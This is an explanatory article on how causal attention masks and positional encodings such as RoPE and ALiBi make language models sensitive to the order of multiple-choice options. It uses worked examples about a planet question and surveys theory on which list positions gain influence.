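# How causal attention and positional encodings make language models sensitive to the order of listed options

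## How a language model reads a list of options and picks one

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Multiple-choice questions are one of the most common ways to test these models. In benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, an evaluator gives the model a question and a lettered list of answers, then records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Anyone who ranks models by their scores assumes that a model's choice depends on the content of the options, not on their order.

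That assumption often fails. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, printed an early example: GPT-4 answered "hen house" to a commonsense question, and "outside of bedroom window" once they had rearranged the same options. Order sensitivity means any change in a model's answer or probabilities that comes only from reordering the options. To see where it could come from, it helps to follow one question all the way through the network:

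> Which planet has the most known moons?
> A. Jupiter
> B. Saturn
> C. Uranus
> D. Neptune
> Answer:

Saturn is right, and Jupiter is a plausible rival, so a model may well give both of them a fair share of its probability.

### From text to attention weights

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The letter "B", the full stop after it and the word "Saturn" become separate tokens. The network then looks up a learned vector for each token as its starting state. Before any information about position is introduced, "Saturn" has the same vector wherever it appears in the list.

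*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design built for translation. Most current language models keep only its second half, the decoder. A decoder-only transformer computes a representation of each token from that token and the ones before it, then predicts the next token from the last token's representation.

The central operation is attention. Three learned matrices turn the state of token *i* into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention score of token *i* for token *j* is the match between a query and a key,

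$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where *d* is the length of these vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Token *i* receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights always sum to 1, a token's weight can fall even when its score stays the same. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the last score to 1 lowers the first weight to about 58%.

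The sum in the softmax stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity, which the softmax converts to a weight of zero. The mask exists so that, during training, the model can predict the next token at every position in one pass over a text without using the token it is meant to predict.

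The mask lets later options in a list draw on more context than earlier ones. In the planet question, the state of "Jupiter" can include information from the question and the letter A, but not from Saturn, Uranus or Neptune. The state of "Neptune" can include information from all three other options. If Neptune moves to the top of the list, its state can no longer include information from any of them, while the state of "Jupiter", now further down, can include information from Neptune.

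### Layers and the readout token

A transformer repeats this operation in layer after layer, and each layer runs several attention heads side by side with their own matrices (eight in the 2017 design). A residual connection carries each token's state forward unchanged and adds the layer's output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does the following to the state $h_i$ of token *i*:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{attention}(h_1, \ldots, h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{feedforward}(h_i).$$

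The feedforward part works on each token separately, so tokens interact only through attention, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. From the second layer on, tokens attend to states that already contain information from earlier tokens. The colon after "Answer" can attend to all four planets whatever their order, but each planet's state depends on which planets were listed before it, and this is enough for order to affect the output.

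That colon is the readout token, the last token of the prompt. A learned matrix turns its final state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to get an answer from a model whose probabilities are accessible, which is to take the option letter whose token has the highest probability.

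Suppose the four letters get scores of 1.8 for A (Jupiter), 2.0 for B (Saturn), 0 for C and −0.5 for D. Among these four, B then has about 49% of the probability and A about 40%. The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.2, so a reordering that raises Jupiter's score by 0.3 relative to Saturn's changes the answer. If the margin were 5, the same shift would change the probabilities slightly but not the answer.

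To output the correct letter, the network has to recognise Saturn as the right planet and also carry the information that Saturn is option B to the readout token. Evaluators can instead let the model write out its answer, but the two methods sometimes disagree. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which itself relies on letter scores, cites an earlier comparison in which the written answers were more robust to reordering in such cases. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its reasoning is added to the prompt as further tokens under the same mask, and the letter comes after them.

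### How position enters

The score formula above contains no position numbers. Two tokens with the same state have the same key, so a query matches both equally well wherever they appear. Designers usually add a positional encoding, which feeds a token's position number, or its distance from another token, into the computation. Different types of encoding do this at different points.

Vaswani and colleagues encoded absolute position by adding a vector $p_i$ for position *i* to the token's starting vector $x_i$, so the network begins with $x_i + p_i$. They tried both learned vectors and vectors made of sines and cosines, and got nearly identical results. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned vectors. Moving "Saturn" down the list changes this sum, and therefore the query, key and value computed from it.

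**Rotary positional encoding (RoPE).** Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, left the starting vectors alone and rotated the queries and keys instead, by an angle proportional to position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), the fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. For a single pair with speed θ, the match is proportional to $\cos(\varphi + (i-j)\theta)$, where φ is the angle between query and key before rotation.

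When a query and a key point the same way, so that φ is zero, moving the key from 10 tokens back to 20 lowers the cosine only slightly in a pair of dimensions with θ = 0.01, from 0.995 to 0.980. In the fastest pair, the cosine rises from −0.84 to 0.41. Su and colleagues describe RoPE as making the match decay with distance. Their derivation puts an upper bound on the size of the match, and their plot shows that this bound tends to fall with distance, but an individual score can still rise when an option moves further away.

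**Distance penalties.** Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed a blunter method under the name ALiBi, for attention with linear biases. It subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j).$$

The slope *m* differs from head to head and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. If two tokens match equally well, one 8 tokens back and the other 24, the steepest head gives the nearer one about 3,000 times as much weight, while the shallowest gives it about 6% more.

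RoPE and ALiBi both change the attention scores but not the value vectors, as Press and colleagues point out. In a given layer, position therefore affects how much of the value vector for "Saturn" another token receives. It affects the content of that vector only indirectly, through how earlier layers mixed information across tokens.

A decoder-only transformer can work without positional encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models and found them competitive with standard ones. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states, could predict absolute positions throughout the network. The researchers conjecture that the causal mask lets the network estimate how many tokens precede each token. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly at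 position *i* gives the first token a weight of 1/*i*, so the size of that token's contribution could indicate *i*.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that weights exist with which the first layer recovers absolute positions and later layers compute distances from them. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) suggest that position information may also come from the similarity between token states, which is higher for neighbouring tokens than for distant ones, sometimes even before training. Wu and colleagues doubt that the mask imitates a positional encoding and think it simply biases attention towards the start of the text. Researchers have not settled which of these a given trained model relies on.

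RoPE has dominated among open decoder-only models since 2022, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026). However, BLOOM uses ALiBi, and Kimi K3 has no explicit encoding in its attention and gets position information implicitly from another kind of layer. Models also commonly apply RoPE only partially. Several early RoPE models, including GPT-J and Pythia, rotated only a quarter of the dimensions (*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, 2026), and some layers in Command R7B and SmolLM3 have no positional encoding (*Shifting Mechanisms*, 2026). A result about "RoPE models" may therefore not apply to every current system.

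### Place, label and option text

"Option B" in the planet question combines three facts about an option: its place in the list, its label (the letter printed beside it), and its option text (what it says). *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) separates labels from ordering in its formal description of a multiple-choice prompt. Its own version of the prompt replaces the letters with identical dashes, but the list still has a first and a last place.

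Most experiments keep the letters in alphabetical order and move the texts beneath them. A common scheme uses the cyclic orderings, the K rotations of a list of K options, in which every option takes every place once:

| Ordering | First place, A | Second place, B | Third place, C | Fourth place, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Jupiter | Saturn | Uranus | Neptune |
| Rotated by one | Neptune | Jupiter | Saturn | Uranus |
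| Rotated by two | Uranus | Neptune | Jupiter | Saturn |
| Rotated by three | Saturn | Uranus | Neptune | Jupiter |

Imagine a model that answers A all four times. It has picked four different planets, so the texts are clearly not deciding the matter. One explanation is a label prior, a preference for a letter such as A whatever option it stands for. Another is position bias, a systematic preference for content at certain places, whatever it says. The rotations cannot tell the two apart. As a simple model, let an option's score be a sum of three terms:

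$$\text{score} = u(\text{text}) + \lambda(\text{label}) + \beta(\text{place}).$$

The letter A labels the first option in every row of the table, so λ(A) and β(first) appear only as a sum. A bonus of 1 predicts the same answers whether it belongs entirely to the letter or entirely to the position. Adding more questions or running all 24 orderings of the option texts doesn't separate the two effects. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary which letter labels each position, so that A sometimes labels the third option, or remove the letters.

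Researchers know that their experiments can mix the effect of an option's letter with the effect of its position, but the terms they use often obscure this. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the correct answer to one position at a time, keeps the letters in their usual order, and calls the measured effect position bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same design and acknowledges that it "cannot separate token-level and positional bias". Zheng and colleagues estimate a "prior" for each letter from reordered prompts, and state that it includes position bias because each letter is tied to a position.

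The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option text changes across the orderings tested. It measures how often order matters without identifying which of the two is at work. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, define it over the cyclic orderings and count by text, not letter. The model that always answers A therefore flips on the planet question. A model that answers B, C, D and A down the rows of the table does not flip, because it has chosen Saturn each time. A model that always chooses Jupiter does not flip either, although its answer is wrong. The four cyclic orderings can miss a change that one of the other twenty would expose, so the flip rate over them can be lower than the rate over all orderings but never higher.

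The flip rate also doesn't show which options a model switches to. Two models may each change their answer on 30 questions out of 100, with one switching to A nearly every time and the other spreading its changed answers evenly over the letters. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that an answer changes only when the model is uncertain between the leading options and its preference for certain positions tips the balance. In the worked example above, the uncertainty would correspond to the margin of 0.2 and the preference to the push of 0.3.

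The causal mask and the positional encoding may be what pushes a model towards an option because of its place in the list. The architecture makes such order effects possible, and one can work out how from the formulas without training a model. The size and direction of the effects in a trained model, such as whether it leans towards A, towards C or hardly at all, also depend on its trained weights.

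## Why reordering the same tokens can change the output

Only two parts of a decoder-only transformer, the causal mask and the positional encoding, let token order affect its output. A model with neither gives the same output for every order of the prompt's tokens. A three-token prompt, made up of the options Jupiter and Saturn followed by the readout token, is enough to show the effect of adding each part back.

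### Without a mask or a positional encoding

Let every token attend to all *n* tokens of the prompt, including the later ones. The attention output for token *i* is then

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Shuffling the prompt doesn't change the starting vector for "Saturn" or any other token, because these vectors contain no information about position. In the first layer, Saturn's score for "Jupiter" also stays the same, because it is the match between Saturn's query and Jupiter's key. The denominator adds up the same *n* exponentials in a different order, so every weight is unchanged. The output then adds up the same weighted value vectors in a different order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) points out that addition is commutative, so this sum is also the same.

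"Saturn" therefore leaves the attention step with the same vector as before, only at a different place in the list. The residual connection, normalisation and feedforward network each work on one token at a time, so they can't add information about order. After one layer, the shuffled prompt has the same states as the original, shuffled in the same way, and the same argument applies to every later layer. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves this as a theorem, using the same induction over layers. This property is called permutation equivariance, which means that shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

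The readout token thus has the same final state for every order of the tokens before it, so the model's probabilities are identical. In practice, the probabilities can differ very slightly because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, built a model whose answers don't depend on the order of the options, and had to run it at higher numerical precision for this reason.

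A network with neither causal attention nor positional encodings is a bag-of-words model, and it would be useless for lettered questions. The prompts "A. Jupiter B. Saturn" and "A. Saturn B. Jupiter" contain the same tokens, so it would give the letter B the same probability in both. If it got one right, it would get the other wrong. A model needs token order to match each letter to its option. Evaluators want the model to register the order of tokens within an option but choose the same text when whole options are swapped. McIlroy-Young and colleagues show that modifying both the attention mask and the position numbers can guarantee this.

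### Positional encoding in a single layer

With a positional encoding restored, one layer is enough for order to matter. Suppose Jupiter and Saturn have equal content scores for the readout token's query. Jupiter is two tokens before the readout token, and Saturn is one token before.

With ALiBi, the distance penalty that Press and colleagues proposed, a head with slope 0.5 subtracts 1 from Jupiter's score and 0.5 from Saturn's. Of the attention that goes to the two options, Jupiter receives

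$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.378$$

and Saturn receives 0.622. The readout token also attends to itself, which lowers both numbers but leaves their ratio alone. After a swap, Saturn has 0.378 and Jupiter 0.622. Heads with gentler slopes split the attention more evenly.

The attention output changes along with the weights. In the original order, the readout token receives $0.378\,v_J + 0.622\,v_S$, where $v_J$ and $v_S$ are the value vectors of the two planets. Swapping the options adds $0.244\,(v_J - v_S)$ to that sum, which is zero only if the two value vectors are identical.

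RoPE gives a similar result by a different calculation. Suppose a single pair of dimensions rotates by 1 radian per token, the query and both keys are unit vectors pointing the same way before rotation, and the scores are not scaled by $\sqrt{d}$. Saturn's score is then cos 1 ≈ 0.540 and Jupiter's is cos 2 ≈ −0.416, which gives weights of 0.722 for Saturn and 0.278 for Jupiter. As before, swapping the options swaps the weights.

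The nearer option gets more attention in both examples, but with RoPE that depends on the starting angle. If both keys start two radians away from the query, in the direction that the rotation undoes, the match is perfect at a distance of two tokens. Jupiter's score becomes 1 and Saturn's 0.540, so the farther option gets 0.613 of the attention and the nearer one 0.387. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proves more generally that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose weight is largest at exactly that distance. It also proves that for random queries and keys with normally distributed entries, the average match is zero at every distance, so RoPE has no built-in preference for nearby tokens in that case. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, reach a compatible conclusion about transformers that recommend products. In their analysis, relative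 encodings can tilt the recommendations towards a user's older or newer behaviour, depending on how strong the positional signal is.

Training also determines how much a model uses the fast pairs. In Gemma 7B, the same study of RoPE found that the query and key components were on average longest in the slowest pairs at every layer, and longer components can contribute more to the score. If the pair in the worked example turned by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token instead of one radian, attention would be split evenly between Jupiter and Saturn to within a few parts in a billion. But some heads rely on the fast pairs, particularly in the first and last layers, and a few of these attend almost purely by position, for example always to the previous token. RoPE can therefore make the order of two neighbouring options decisive in some heads while having almost no effect in others.

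In models that add position vectors to the token embeddings, such as GPT-2, swapping two options also changes the value vectors, and so the content that the readout token receives. RoPE and ALiBi give the same attention scores if the whole prompt shifts by ten tokens, but a swap changes the distances between tokens and so can change the scores.

Real options also vary in length. If a one-token option at the top of a list swaps places with a five-token option at the bottom, every option in between moves four tokens farther from the question and four tokens closer to the readout token. Attention scores involving those middle options can therefore change, even though each keeps its place in the list.

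### The causal mask without positional encoding

In a one-layer network with a causal mask but no positional encoding, the order of the options still makes no difference to the readout token. This token comes last, so it can attend to every token despite the mask, and the starting vectors it attends to contain no information about order. The proof for the unmasked network therefore applies to this token unchanged.

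*Position Coupling* (2024) states as a proposition that a one-layer decoder without positional encoding predicts the same next token for any two prompts that contain the same tokens and end with the same one. Such a network has to give "12+34=" and "13+24=" the same continuation, although the sums are 46 and 37. The paper calculates that no network of this kind could exceed 6.2% accuracy on three-digit addition or 0.13% on five-digit addition.

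With a second layer, the order of earlier tokens can change the states of all later tokens, including the last one. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains this with the sequences *a, b, c* and *b, a, c*. In the first layer, the first token can attend only to itself, which is *a* in one sequence and *b* in the other. From the second position on, the available tokens are the same in both sequences. But in the second layer, every later token can attend to the first layer's output at the first position, which differs between the two sequences.

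The effect is easy to calculate if each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this assumption to describe a network with random weights, in which queries and keys have not yet learned to match. Leave out the residual connection and the feedforward part, and let the value vectors pass through unchanged. Each state is then a mixture of the three starting vectors:

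| Token | Mixture after one layer | Mixture after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (first) | all Jupiter | all Jupiter |
| Saturn (second) | 1/2 Jupiter, 1/2 Saturn | 3/4 Jupiter, 1/4 Saturn |
| Readout token | 1/3 Jupiter, 1/3 Saturn, 1/3 readout | 11/18 Jupiter, 5/18 Saturn, 2/18 readout |

After one layer, Jupiter and Saturn have equal shares in the readout token's state. In the second layer, the readout token takes a third of each state in the middle column. Jupiter's share is therefore

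$$\tfrac13\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{11}{18},$$

while Saturn's is a third of 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/18. The readout token gives the same weight to both options' states, but Saturn's state is already half Jupiter. The reverse can't happen, because the mask stops Jupiter from attending to Saturn. If the options change places, Saturn has 11/18 and Jupiter 5/18.

Residual connections shrink the difference in this example. If each layer keeps half of a token's old state and takes the other half from attention, Chowdhury's formula gives the first option 23/72 of the readout token's state, the second option 17/72 and the readout token itself 32/72. The gap between the options falls from a third of the total to a twelfth. Order still matters, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly each layer mixes tokens. The calculation also predicts which positions gain influence with many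 layers and long prompts, but three tokens and two layers are enough to show that the mask alone can make a model sensitive to order.

The causal mask also makes attention weights depend on how many tokens come before. The softmax for a token in position *i* has *i* terms in its denominator, so moving an option down the list spreads its tokens' attention over more tokens. This changes the weights even if no individual score changes. It also gives the model some information about absolute position, which RoPE alone does not put into the scores.

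Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for absolute position information in trained RoPE models. They predicted attention scores from the distance between tokens, with a free parameter for every distance, and measured how much more of the variation absolute position could explain. They then removed the causal mask, without retraining, and measured again. Over the first five tokens of a text, the extra explained variation fell by 80% in Qwen 2.5 3B, 62% in Llama 3.2 3B and 49% in Mistral 7B. They attribute these shares to the mask and the remainder to position information in the token states. This split assumes that the two sources add up, which they treat as an approximation.

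Most of the measured effect was gone after about 25 tokens. The planet question is roughly that long, but many benchmark prompts put instructions or solved examples first, so their lists begin much later, where the growing denominator probably matters little. An option can still attend strongly to the options before it, however long the prompt is, so the mixing in the table above doesn't have to fade in the same way.

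### Earlier work on models without positional encodings

According to Irie, a stack of masked attention layers can use token order without a positional encoding, but unmasked attention and a single masked layer cannot. Irie therefore calls the original transformer paper's explanation of why a decoder needs a positional encoding incomplete. In that paper, Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a network without recurrence or convolution needs added information about position to use order.

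Researchers had early evidence of this. Irie traces the use of asymmetric masks to encode order to work by Shen and colleagues in 2018. In *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (2019), Irie and co-workers trained decoder-only models without positional encodings and found that they had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, than versions with sine and cosine encodings. According to Irie's later review, the first layer attended mainly to the newest token and the second spread its attention evenly over the context, much like the pattern in the two-layer example. Tsai and colleagues also showed in 2019 that causal attention is not permutation-equivariant, as Zuo and colleagues recount.

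The result was then overlooked, and when Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that models without positional encodings stay competitive, many later papers treated the finding as new. Irie quotes several of them and suspects that social media attention to the first preprint, which did not mention the earlier work, helped spread the misattribution. The 2019 models performed better without encodings, while those of Haviv and colleagues performed slightly worse.

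A 2022 comparison by Haviv and colleagues fits the proof particularly well. They also removed the encodings from BERT, a transformer whose tokens attend in both directions, and only the model with the causal mask kept its performance. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed this up with a network whose weights were random and frozen and whose inputs were random vectors. Probes could still estimate each token's position, and they did better as the number of layers grew. Neither learning nor the meaning of words could explain this result.

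A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can find in it. *Round and Round We Go!* raises a related doubt about the proof that a masked network can recover absolute positions. The proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate almost any function, so it may reveal little about networks of practical size. The paper also proves that a head without positional encoding cannot reproduce the sharp, purely positional attention patterns that RoPE makes possible. So the mask makes a network sensitive to order, but it doesn't do everything that an explicit encoding does.

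### From attention to a changed answer

A different mixture in the readout token's state changes the answer only if it changes the scores enough. To keep letters out of the calculation, suppose the model answers with the name of the planet. Suppose also that a readout state made up entirely of Saturn would raise Saturn's score relative to Jupiter's by 1.5, and that one made up entirely of Jupiter would lower it by the same amount. In the two-layer example without residual connections, whichever planet stands first then gains

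$$1.5 \times \left(\tfrac{11}{18} - \tfrac{5}{18}\right) = 0.5.$$

Let the rest of the network prefer Saturn by some margin that doesn't depend on order. With Saturn in first place, the difference between the two scores is the margin plus 0.5. With Jupiter in first place, it is the margin minus 0.5. For two options, the softmax turns a difference *D* into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-D})$:

| Margin for Saturn | Saturn listed first | Jupiter listed first | Does the answer change? |
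|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | difference 0.8, Saturn 69% | difference −0.2, Saturn 45% | Yes |
| 3 | difference 3.5, Saturn 97% | difference 2.5, Saturn 92% | No |

The bonus for the first place is the same in both rows, but it changes the sign of only the small margin. Under this model, a swap changes the answer exactly when the margin is smaller than the bonus for the better place. With four options, the worst ordering puts the strongest rival in the most favoured place and the leading option in the least favoured one. That ordering can overturn any margin smaller than the difference between the bonuses for those two places.

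So a flip rate depends on both a model's position bonus and its margins. If two models give the first option the same bonus of 0.5, but 30% of the first model's margins are below 0.5 and only 5% of the second's are, swapping two options will change six times as many answers in the first. The second model may have learned more of the answers without any difference in its attention. Probabilities are more sensitive to order than answers are. The swap moves Saturn from 97% to 92% without changing the chosen planet, and an evaluator who records only the choice will miss this.

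In an actual network, the bonus varies with the value vectors of the particular options, the attention they receive and how the output matrix converts the readout state into scores. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 7B answers an MMLU question correctly in the original order and wrongly when the options are reversed. Order effects can therefore be large enough to change an answer, but a single flip isn't enough to tell whether the bonus was large or the margin small.

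### What trained weights can undo

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, examine each part of a transformer and conclude, as the proof above does, that only causal attention and positional encoding depend on order. They add that these two operations "will inevitably bring undesirable position bias". The derivation doesn't support a claim that strong, because it proves that reordering can change the output but doesn't set a minimum size for the change or determine which position is favored.

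The two-layer example shows how training could shrink the effect. Suppose the second option puts a share ε of its first-layer attention on the first option and the rest on itself. If the readout token still attends evenly, the gap between the two options' contributions is 2ε/3. With the earlier push of 1.5, the bonus for the first place is exactly ε. Even attention in the first layer (ε = 0.5) gives the same bonus of 0.5 as before. If the second option attends almost entirely to itself, with ε = 0.02, the bonus is only 0.02, too small to change any but the closest decisions. The softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, so some effect remains, but the model can still choose the same answer in both orders.

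Training could also shift the advantage to the option listed second, without any change to the mask. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the readout token's second-layer query matches a mixed state better than a pure one, so that the token gives 0.6 of its attention to the second option's state and 0.2 each to the first option's state and its own. The second option then contributes about 61% of the final mixture and the first about 33%.

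The positional encoding and the mask can also work against each other. Wu and colleagues find that the mask increases the influence of early tokens from layer to layer, which counteracts the preference for nearby tokens that RoPE can create within a layer. The output matrix may matter too. If it changes both planets' scores by the same amount when the mixture shifts, the difference between the scores stays the same. Chowdhury, whose formula describes untrained networks, says the bias it predicts is not insurmountable.

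## What theory predicts about which places are favoured

Theories about which positions a transformer favours grew out of work on long prompts. Chowdhury describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, one of which answered the question, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was high when the document was near the beginning or end and dropped when it was in the middle, a U-shaped pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle". Several theories now derive all or part of this U from the causal mask, the positional encoding and the residual connections. A lettered list is much shorter than a set of documents and takes up one small part of the prompt, so a theory that explains the U may still predict little about options A to D.

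### How influence drains towards the first token

Wu and colleagues treat the causal mask as a directed graph. Each token is a node, and an arrow runs from token *j* to token *i* if *i* may attend to *j*. Over several layers, information can travel between tokens directly or through other tokens. Only the first token has a path to every other token.

To find out how much each input token contributes in the end, they multiply the attention matrices of all the layers:

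$$P = A^{(t)} \cdots A^{(1)} A^{(0)}.$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of token *i*'s final mixture that comes from input token *j*. Their main theorem states that, as layers are added, the first token's share tends to 1 for every token *i*, while the share of any later token *j* shrinks at least as fast as

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

where ε is a minimum attention weight. Such a minimum exists because they assume that the query and key matrices stay bounded, and the softmax then never gives a weight of zero.

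The proof repeats one step for each layer. The mask keeps the states of the *j* − 1 tokens before token *j* free of anything from *j*. Every later token gives each of those *j* − 1 tokens a weight of at least ε, so in each layer at least (*j* − 1)ε of the later token's mixture comes from states that contain nothing of *j*. The first token has no predecessors to dilute it. In the three-token example without residual connections, Jupiter's share of the readout token's state is 61% after two layers and 99.8% after ten.

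In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway. The readout token can give "Jupiter" a low weight, but it can't separate what "Saturn" and "Uranus" have already absorbed from "Jupiter". Lee and Clark changed the attention rule so that a token gives less direct weight to an earlier token that closely matches the state just before its own. Language modelling and retrieval both improved.

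The graph may also help explain attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content. According to Wu and colleagues, Gu and colleagues found that the sink stays on the first token of the whole text even when each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. When the mask lets every token attend to a whole block of prefix tokens, sinks form across that block. In both cases, the sinks are the tokens from which all others can be reached in the graph.

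However, the theorem applies to the product of all layers, not to any single head. In the three-token example, no token gives the first token more weight than any other, yet the first token ends up with nearly all the weight in the product. A head that puts most of its own weight on the first token has to learn to do so. *Round and Round We Go!* describes one in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text.

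At the theorem's limit, the order of the options would make no difference, because the readout token's state would contain information only about the first token, which is usually a start marker or the first word of the instructions. The model would then answer every question the same way. Working models are clearly far from that limit, so the theorem gives the direction of drift but not the size of its effect on a list.

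### Distance penalties and the most influential distance

ALiBi pulls the other way, because it subtracts a penalty of *m* per token of distance. In a single layer, the weight falls exponentially with distance. Over many layers, however, information from *x* tokens back can take many routes to its destination, and the number of routes grows with *x*. Each route covers the same total distance and so collects the same total penalty, *mx*. Wu and colleagues multiply the two effects, with *t* + 1 layers:

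$$P_{ij} \propto \binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}, \qquad x = i-j,$$

up to constant factors. The product peaks at a distance of

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

A 24-layer model has *t* = 23 because the formula numbers layers from 0. With a slope of 0.5, the peak is about 35 tokens back. If all content scores are equal and the text is long enough, each layer carries information forward by 1.54 tokens on average, which adds up to 37 tokens over 24 layers. With ALiBi's gentlest slope in an eight-head model, 1/256, the peak is almost 5,900 tokens back, so in most prompts the earliest tokens would have the most influence.

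In the planet question, the four names are between 3 and 15 tokens before the final colon, if each name is one token. All of them are closer to the colon than the peak is, so even at a slope of 0.5 the formula favours Jupiter, the option listed first. ALiBi penalises Jupiter most in each layer, but over 24 layers the extra routes outweigh the penalty.

The constant factors weaken this prediction considerably. They depend on how widely the content scores vary, and they compound from layer to layer. Even if no two content scores differ by more than 1, the upper and lower bounds in the proof differ by a factor of more than 10²⁵ for 24 layers at this slope. The bounds describe a trend over long distances but are too loose to rank two options four tokens apart in a trained model.

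For RoPE, the same analysis covers only the slowest-turning pair of dimensions, on the grounds that trained models mostly use slow pairs. The resulting decay is much gentler than ALiBi's, roughly $e^{-x^2\theta^2}$ at a distance of x tokens for a pair that turns by θ per token. With 24 layers and θ = 0.0001, the formula peaks around 34,000 tokens back, but most prompts are far shorter than that. Wang and colleagues also describe the mask and RoPE as having opposite effects, but on a 30-token prompt this version of RoPE has almost no effect.

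### What training data can add

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks on a task that resembles a lettered list. Each input contains eight items, each followed by a label, and then a query item. The network has to output the label of the listed item in the same class as the query. The test classes never occur in training, so the network has to retrieve the label from the list instead of memorising it.

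To measure a preference between two positions, the researchers put the same item at both and attached the correct label to one of them. They then swapped the roles of the two positions and compared accuracy, using 10,000 sequences for each arrangement. Using the same item at both positions rules out any effect of the item itself.

In one set of runs, the correct item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training sequences. The trained networks still favoured early positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias with every positional encoding tested. The first position's advantage over the middle was larger than the middle's advantage over the last. A distance penalty with slope 0.8 reduced the bias considerably, and RoPE reduced it a little, as the theory predicts.

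Other runs placed the correct item first or last equally often. Two-layer networks with RoPE or sinusoidal positional encodings learned to favour both ends, but networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning. If the mask merely imitated a positional encoding, these networks should have learned to favour the end too. This result is the main evidence for the view that the mask itself creates a bias towards the start.

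Networks with a positional encoding also learned to favour the middle, or only the end, when the training data rewarded it. The U-shape appeared only when the data favoured both ends. In these experiments, the architecture set a default, and a positional encoding let the data override it. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on exams where the right answer tended to be third could learn to favour the third place. Wu and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text contains a positional bias strong enough to do this.

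### A U-shape before training

Chowdhury reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the U-shape exists before a model has learned from any data. The main addition to the earlier theory is the residual connection. If each layer keeps half of a token's old state and takes half from even attention, the three-token example works out as follows:

| Token | Mixture after one layer | Mixture after two layers |
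|---|---|---|
| Jupiter (first) | all Jupiter | all Jupiter |
| Saturn (second) | 1/4 Jupiter, 3/4 Saturn | 7/16 Jupiter, 9/16 Saturn |
| Readout token | 1/6 Jupiter, 1/6 Saturn, 2/3 readout | 23/72 Jupiter, 17/72 Saturn, 32/72 readout |

The values in the last row form a U shape, higher at both ends than in the middle. Without residual connections, they would be 44/72, 20/72 and 8/72. The causal mask raises the first value, and the residual connection raises the last by preserving the last token's own state.

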